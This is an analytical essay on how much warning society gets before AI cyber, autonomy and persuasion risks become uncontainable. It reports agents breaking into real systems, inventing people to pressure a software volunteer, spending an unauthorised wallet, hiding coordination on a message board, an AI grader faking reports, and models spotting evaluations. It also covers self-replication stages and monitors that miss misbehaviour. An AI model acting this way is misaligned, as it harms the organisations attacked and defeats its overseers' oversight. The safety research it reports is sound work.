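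An effective defence may still fail to contain attacks if too few people use it. Organisations had known about these weaknesses for years, but too few acted, even after more than a year of public warnings. Help after an attack was also running short. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, which reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. Some no longer had the capacity to help every victim who came to them. The sample is small, and not all the firms agreed that the industry was struggling. But if such shortages spread, some attacks could continue even though experts know how to stop them.

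The NCSC can also judge only the attacks it has seen, and noisy attacks are the easiest to see. Its officials warned that future tools might be stealthier. GPT-6 Astra had not improved at avoiding detection, which is some evidence that this change had not yet happened, at least for one leading model.

Zero Energy is a better reason to doubt that good practice will be enough for long. A week after reporting that attackers were using familiar methods, the NCSC responded to the new test results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are consistent, since the first was about attackers with cheap models and the second was about what the best models could do with their safeguards off. Those models are still under their developers' control, and the safeguards make misuse harder.

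That protection will weaken when open-weight models catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the start of September 2026, so the Lyptus lag of 5.7 months would bring an open model of similar skill in late February 2027. The Singapore Consensus range of 3 to 12 months would put it between December 2026 and September 2027. Even then, containment might hold on networks where people respond quickly. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reports a longer forecast, that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though an attack that engineers can repair in a day would not be a loss of containment. The February 2027 date is more worrying for defenders who need 18 months to build safeguards. If they had started when Anthropic published its August 2025 report, they would finish at about the same time as an open model reached Astra's skill.

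## Agents that act on their own

In the autonomy domain, the danger is an AI that acts outside its instructions and keeps going when people try to stop it. To keep going, it would have to gain resources such as money and computing power, run somewhere its developer can't reach, and resist shutdown. The danger depends on two separate properties of a model, its tendency to misbehave (how readily it oversteps its instructions) and its ability to survive (whether it could go on running without human help).

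A model can tend to overstep without being able to survive on its own, and the reverse is also possible. If it oversteps in one run out of ten but depends on its developer's computers, the developer can see the problem and switch it off. If it could survive alone but never oversteps, there is nothing to notice or contain. The opening date of the warning interval for autonomy therefore depends on the tendency to overstep, which produces the visible incidents, while the closing date depends mostly on the ability to survive.

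### Incidents during hacking tests

Several of the best-documented incidents happened while testers were measuring hacking skill with some of the models' safeguards turned off. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 such tests with seven models and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test.

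This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, though. Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions in public places, where later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start something like this by itself.

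In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on somebody being careful.

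Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar mistake by one of its models in a test run by Irregular.

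Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### OpenAI's published cases

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most took place in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public. Dating the cases by publication would therefore make it look as if misbehaviour had surged in the autumn.

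In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", a research agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The agent wrote several times in its reasoning that this might not be ethical, but carried on. A second AI that graded the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that cheating becomes more likely in later runs when a scoring program misses it and rewards it.

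In another case, during a test on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September. In the 6 October case, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. This is a problem for developers, who rely on AI graders because people can't read millions of transcripts.

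The best-documented delay concerns the Australian government portal mentioned earlier, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into it on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

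OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. By then three months had passed since the breach, 83 days of it because of OpenAI's delays and nine because of the government's.

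### When the interval opened

For OpenAI, the warning interval began before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May. Agents gradually turned the store into a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage of the store in early July did not know about the board. Their repairs accidentally wiped it, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

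OpenAI therefore had about six weeks in which a better understanding of the May observations might have prevented the break-in. For everyone else, the warning interval began on 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible. By early December, it had lasted four and a half months.

The tendency to cheat is much older than the agents of 2026. OpenAI recalls an agent from about a decade ago that was supposed to finish a boat race in a video game but instead circled endlessly, collecting the same rewards. It cheated in much the same sense as the later agents, but it had no skill that could hurt anyone outside the game. A visible incident in the real world requires ability as well as the tendency, so the first one is likely to come later, and closer to the closing date, than laboratory examples of cheating would suggest.

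### Could an agent survive without help?

UK AISI measures some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself on other computers. The tests cover four stages: getting the model's parameters, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, AISI had tested two models that succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep access.

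The weak stages matter because an agent must complete all four stages. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each stage, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. At 90% per stage, it would do so in 66%.

A single copy would not end containment if people could find it and delete it. Suppose that each copy makes k attempts to replicate before somebody deletes it, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, each copy then leaves kp new ones, and the number of copies can keep growing only if:

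kp > 1

To make at least one new copy of itself on average before people delete it, a copy needs at least eight attempts if each has a 13% chance of success, but only two if the chance is 66%. The date when the warning interval closes therefore depends on how quickly people find and remove copies as well as on what the model can do. If the model became moderately better at each stage of replication, people would have far less time to find and remove each copy.

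RepliBench can't supply a real value for p. Its tasks are simplified and mostly test separate skills, whereas a real agent would have to combine those skills in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. The results are also old. If the score had kept rising at its average pace since 2023, roughly 23 points a year, it would have passed 90% by the end of 2026. That is only a straight-line projection, but it suggests that the weaknesses of 2025 can't be assumed to persist.

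The incidents of 2026 provide newer evidence. In one of Anthropic's four cases, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It found none and used a free email service instead. Getting money was one of the things models did best on RepliBench, so this failure is a small example of how real conditions can be harder than simplified ones. The OpenAI model that spent from somebody's wallet, however, did obtain money.

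OpenAI's agents also showed some ability to keep access. They got back onto the internet on the same day that OpenAI finished rebuilding the shared software store, and later ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. However, the model directing this was still running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company could stop it. In the AISI test, the notes that one agent left for others outlasted its run, but they had an effect only because testers kept starting new runs, unaware that this helped the agents persist.

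### The case for a long interval

The optimistic argument is that agents began to overstep their instructions in the real world while they still depended on other people's computers, so developers can study and correct the problem before any agent can survive alone. The AISI agents lasted three days and the Hugging Face intruders two, and no one has reported lasting damage from either group. On this view, autonomy may offer more warning than biology, where the first visible event could be a successful attack.

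The first half of the argument is well supported. But an interval that opens early is long only if it also closes late, and the incidents provide little evidence about when it will close. Most of the evidence that agents cannot yet survive on their own comes from simplified tests carried out in 2025 and from agents that were trying to pass an exam, not to escape. The argument also assumes that the early incidents are a milder form of the eventual danger, that they will continue for as long as the danger grows, and that people will keep responding to them.

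### Persistence or hidden aims?

The agents of 2026 may have misbehaved because they would not give up, rather than because they had aims of their own. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it.

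AISI also found that faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although others misbehaved even with correct instructions. Anthropic found no sign in any of its incidents that Claude was pursuing a goal beyond the exercise.

If persistence is the cause, clearer limits should help, and they did in a simulation built by AISI. GPT-6 Astra faced a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the outside world, so no real systems were at risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

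This reading makes the incidents less sinister but also less useful as a warning about hidden goals. The warning interval for models that hide their goals may not have begun. A developer that fixed the persistence would see the incidents stop and might wrongly conclude that it had also fixed the more serious problem of hidden goals.

A system can also escape control without any hidden aim. Money, accounts and access help with almost any difficult task, and so does avoiding shutdown before the task is finished. Mythos 5 looked for money only to complete an exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original task.

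The line between an honest mistake and a deliberate violation is also less clear than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. A developer can't rely on an agent that reasons this way to stop, even though the agent has no secret plan.

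### If the visible mistakes stop

Newer models misbehave less often in most tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

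The trend isn't uniform. AISI reported on 28 September that, in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So Astra looks better than its predecessor on ordinary office work but worse on a hard exercise with an apparent way out. The real incidents happened in settings more like the hard exercise.

A fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models are getting better at recognising tests. In 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned this in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

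OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, which is good reason to think some of the improvement is real. But this method can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected an evaluation without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information about misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

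Anthropic's experience shows how a warning system can fail without deliberate concealment. Its pre-release tests did not reveal that misbehaviour this serious was possible, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated, too. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught it.

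None of this can change the opening date, because the incidents of 2026 have already happened. But defenders would lose a way to judge how fast the closing date is approaching. A developer who saw 40 serious incidents one year and 4 the next could not tell from the count alone whether to relax or worry.

### Getting used to incidents

People may also stop reacting to warnings they see too often. This had already happened inside OpenAI by the summer of 2026. The company's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, an incident that Fortune (2026) covered in September. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI did not disclose it at first because the activity looked like more of the misalignment it had already documented.

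The volume has since grown. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many are probably trivial, but an investigator with that many cases may easily overlook one that is fundamentally different, as OpenAI did with the message board in May.

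So far the incidents have still prompted a response. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down", according to the newsletter thezvi. The company also blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which would have prevented several of the incidents had it been done earlier, whatever the agents' motives.

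Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government responded to the breach with plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach's direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". However, this was the first breach of its kind in Australia, and later minor breaches might get less government attention.

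Familiarity with autonomous misbehaviour does the most damage where disclosure is voluntary, because companies may stop reporting incidents that no longer seem remarkable to them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the events on the wiki. Unless the laws change, the public record of such incidents will depend on what developers choose to report.

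## Persuasion and society's ability to respond

AI that changes minds can cause harm directly, for instance by winning votes with false claims or talking people out of their savings. Unlike AI in the other three domains, it can also weaken the public judgement needed to respond to every other danger. After an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, for example, people have to decide how serious the event was and whether to pay for a response, and persuasive AI could interfere with that decision.

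Weaker judgement would lengthen the response time, R, in the other domains. Suppose the warning interval in cyber is 24 months, and safeguards take 18 months to build once a government decides to act. If a dispute about whether the first incident mattered delays that decision by eight months, R rises to 26 months. The safeguards then arrive two months late, even though AI's hacking skill has grown no faster.

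### The argument from damaged judgement

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers what would happen if AI's ability to persuade people improved faster than their ability to resist it. It opens with Wei Dai's prediction that people will one day be able to give a system any conclusion and any audience and get back the arguments that would best convince that audience. Kokotajlo predicts slow progress, improving defences, and some decline in "collective epistemology", society's shared ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one".

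Applied to warnings about AI, the argument has four steps:

1. AI can shift opinion on a large scale.
2. Companies, governments or campaigners will use it to influence AI policy or what the public makes of AI incidents.
3. Corrections will fail to undo the effect.
4. Warnings in the other domains will therefore lead to less action.

Even the modest decline that Kokotajlo predicted could make R longer than the warning interval if the two are already close. A little doubt about an incident may be enough to postpone a vote, even if nobody believes anything absurd. If groups keep their existing views but hold them more firmly, and no source remains that all of them trust, they will also take longer to agree on what an incident meant.

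### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of the first step. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points more than in a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

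A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4, both less than one might expect. The small gain from personal information somewhat eases the concern about messages tailored to each voter's weaknesses. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Training aimed specifically at persuasion can also make a model more persuasive.

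Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In the Science experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports opinion shifts of only 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for conversation or tailoring over a single generic message. The Science experiments had a much larger sample, so they are probably the better guide on conversation. The two studies' findings on tailoring are largely consistent.

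In the same month, Nature published Lin and colleagues' experiments on real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes.

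The effects were larger outside the presidential race. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by roughly 10 points (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). A likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few had a settled view on psychedelics. If so, opinions about an unfamiliar AI incident may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician.

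### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

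AI seems to have won by writing longer replies, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. After the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. A messaging service could in principle impose the same limits. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and a campaign can run thousands of copies at once.

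### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. The table shows how much of the original effect remained when researchers contacted participants again.

| Persuader and subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on the US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| AI models on British policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
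| Human persuaders on British policy | 5–10 months | 5% |

In the last two rows, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of about two points from a single 14-minute conversation is still notable, and it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

Whether this fading protects public judgement depends on how soon people decide. A campaign that floods voters with conversations in the week before an election, or before an emergency vote on an AI incident, needs the effect to last only a few days. If a law takes 18 months to pass, opinion has time to recover unless the campaign keeps returning to the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

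### Accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. In the Science experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate overall. For the newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. In the Nature experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

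The models did not seem to persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both the Science and Nature papers, told Scientific American that a model has to start "making up claims" when it runs out of accurate evidence. This should help the side with more facts. But people were very poor at noticing errors. In the trial against debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

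Fact-checking would not catch every misleading argument either, because accurate claims can still "mislead by omission", as Rand put it in AIhub's account of the research. For example, an AI could truthfully tell people that Hugging Face expelled OpenAI's agents within two days and that nobody has reported lasting damage, without mentioning that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing.

### Paid participants and ordinary voters

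Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. A voter who gets an unwanted message from a campaign can delete it, and most people see many competing messages. The average effect on a whole population therefore depends heavily on how many people have the conversation:

average shift = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached

If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points. Several months later, when the effect on each person had fallen to 1.9 points, the average shift would be 0.1 points. These points are on a scale of agreement, so a one-point change does not mean that one voter in a hundred switched sides. Still, the effect of AI persuasion that reached 5% of voters would be closer to that of ordinary political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say usually changes vote choices by less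 than one percentage point.

The formula also shows that wide reach can make up for weak persuasion. The covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for one open conversation. Applied to every user, though, it would shift average opinion about twice as much as open conversations with one user in twenty, which would produce an average shift of 0.018. An effect as small as 0.034 could be partly chance, so the comparison is mainly an illustration.

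Few campaigns could reach everyone, but the companies that run popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people a week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The companies plainly have a special stake in AI regulation, though not in most political questions.

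### From opinion to action

Campaigners often need people to act, not just agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Participants counted as having signed only if they gave their name and email address on a separate website.

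The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Focusing on facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signatures mostly among people who did.

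This makes the small effects on average opinion less reassuring than they seem. A group trying to block an AI law, or to force one through, could use AI to get people who already agree with it to write to their representatives, without having to convert a majority. Legislators might then see a surge of public feeling that did not appear in opinion polls. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were again paid to sit through the conversation, so nobody knows how many would do something more demanding.

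### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

The clearest case of political AI in normal use is the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Poynter figures cited in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 such ads by 4 September. By 11 October the count had risen to 220, with spending of $137 million.

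The AI ads that researchers identified nevertheless accounted for less than 3% of advertising spending in the election cycle, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October. The true share may be higher, since researchers can miss AI use that campaigns do not disclose. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice that AI had helped to make them.

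Spending on the ads does not show that they worked. The figures cover the cost of promoting any ad made partly with AI, and in some ads AI only replaced stock footage, such as a handshake, which gives them no obvious reason to persuade better than filmed ones. At the other extreme, the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented speech. Comparing election results would not show whether the ads worked either, because about 90% of them came from Republican-affiliated groups, so it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of party. The ads were also one-way messages, which were less persuasive than conversation in the Science experiments.

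The ads may do more damage to trust than to any candidate. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude, "I'm not going to believe anything". Under the argument from damaged judgement, this is the worst outcome, because a voter who thought this way would also doubt a genuine video or an accurate report of an AI incident. So far this is a researcher's concern, and the effect has not been measured.

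### Would anyone use it on AI incidents?

The midterms support part of the second step, since campaigns went from almost ignoring AI to adopting it within two years. They do not show that anyone has used persuasive AI to change how the public understands an AI incident. There is a clear motive to do so, because an incident can lead to regulation that costs developers a great deal or helps their rivals. There is also an opportunity, since even honest experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in meant, and an interested party could promote whichever of their views suited it.

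AI systems could also persuade people for their own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could influence its auditors. The agent in AISI's tests that invented people to pressure a software volunteer was a crude example of this kind of persuasion. A more persuasive agent might have succeeded. A developer's safety staff make similar decisions when they judge whether to trust a model's explanation of its own behaviour.

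### Can corrections keep up?

The third step, that corrections will fail, is the weakest in the argument, because people can use the same technology to argue for the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment where conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another where AI persuaded people to believe them. If AI can persuade in both directions, the result depends on how many people each side reaches. Suppose one side has conversations with 10% of voters and the other with 8%, each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, and opposing effects cancel out. Average opinion among voters then shifts by about 0.26 points, compared with 1.3 if only the first side took part.

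However, false beliefs about AI incidents are harder to correct than most conspiracy theories. Anyone can look up the evidence that people landed on the Moon, but the evidence about why an agent attacked a company is mostly in the developer's records, which outsiders may see months later or not at all. An AI used to correct false beliefs can't supply facts that the people using it don't have, so its success depends on disclosure rules. California's rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

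Loss of trust is also a different problem from false belief. Good evidence may change the mind of someone who wrongly thinks an incident was harmless, but it will not persuade someone who has decided that all evidence is probably fake, whether it comes from a person or an AI. The experiments provide little evidence about this loss of trust because their participants were willing to listen.

Even if corrections did fail, other domains would be affected unevenly. Software companies can fix a flaw without asking the public, and OpenAI paused Astra's training without waiting for voters to agree on what had happened. New laws need political support, so damaged public judgement could delay Australia's proposed AI regulator far more than it would delay a security patch. The effect would be most serious where safeguards have to be compulsory because developers have too little incentive to adopt them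 voluntarily.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion differently

Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks included persuasion as a category with its own risk levels. The updated policy tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules on model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

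Persuasion fits those criteria badly. It usually works through many conversations rather than in an instant, and most of its effect fades. Researchers can measure a change of opinion, but they can't easily connect it to deaths or financial losses. OpenAI's decision is therefore reasonable if persuasion is judged only by its direct harm. But if persuasion damages people's judgement, the harm would appear in other categories, as a slower response to a cyberattack or a runaway agent, and a test that assesses each category separately will miss it.

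Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Including behaviour is sensible because the petition trials found no link between changing people's opinions and getting them to act. But "substantially" is as vague as the wording of the cyber thresholds, and it is unclear whether a shift of 12.9 points that falls to 1.9 within a year would count.

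The difference affects whether anyone will officially recognise a warning. A sufficiently alarming test result could cross a published threshold at Google DeepMind and oblige the company to respond, but no result on persuasion alone would do so at OpenAI. The finding that AI can beat world-champion debaters came from researchers at Oxford, UK AISI and other institutions, not from a developer's announcement that its model had reached a dangerous level. Outside researchers can keep measuring how persuasive released models are, but they can't see who is using them or for what. They are therefore likely to notice a new capability before they notice a covert campaign that uses it. The Zurich researchers' experiment on Reddit, for example, became known only because they disclosed it.

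## How defences change what can be contained

The closing date is when AI capability overtakes defence, so better defences can postpone it. Suppose, for illustration, that a single scale could measure both. If defence is L points ahead, capability rises c points a year and defence rises d points a year, then:

time until the closing date = L / (c − d)

If capability rises 14 points a year, a 20-point lead lasts 1.4 years when defence does not improve, 2 years when it gains 4 points a year and 5 years when it gains 10. If defence gains 14 or more, the lead never closes. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with capability rising twice as fast.

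| Defence gains per year | Lead lasts if capability rises 14 a year | Lead lasts if capability rises 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 points | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 points | 5.0 years | 1.1 years |

A defensive effort worth 10 points a year adds more than three and a half years at the slower pace and about five months at the faster pace.

No scale exists for measuring the strength of defences, and one would be hard to build. Attackers look for the weakest target, so an average level of defence can be misleading. Defences also tend to improve in steps, when a patch or vaccine arrives, and these protect nobody until people use them. Defenders have AI too, so faster progress in AI may speed up defence as well as attack.

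### The adaptation buffer

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few companies' most expensive models and spreads later. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, objects to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. She argues that once somebody reaches a given level of AI ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to stop that ability from spreading would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner would instead use the time before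 it spreads to strengthen defences.

She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases so that it ends later, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities sooner so that it begins earlier. She accepts that it may still be too short if several threats arrive at once, or if the security of critical infrastructure proves very hard to overhaul.

Britain's AISI has measured part of this buffer for cyber by matching open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. The 7-month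 figure comes from The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. On one of these, The Last Ones, another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. But a long attempt at the network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

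Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At a lag of 4 to 7 months, an equally good open model would have appeared between early August and early November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would reproduce a jump that large. In October, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as the newer Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges, so the buffer had lasted about six months for the skills those ranges test. On 2 June, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many of its rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and one open model reached that level in less than five.

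### Finding and fixing software flaws

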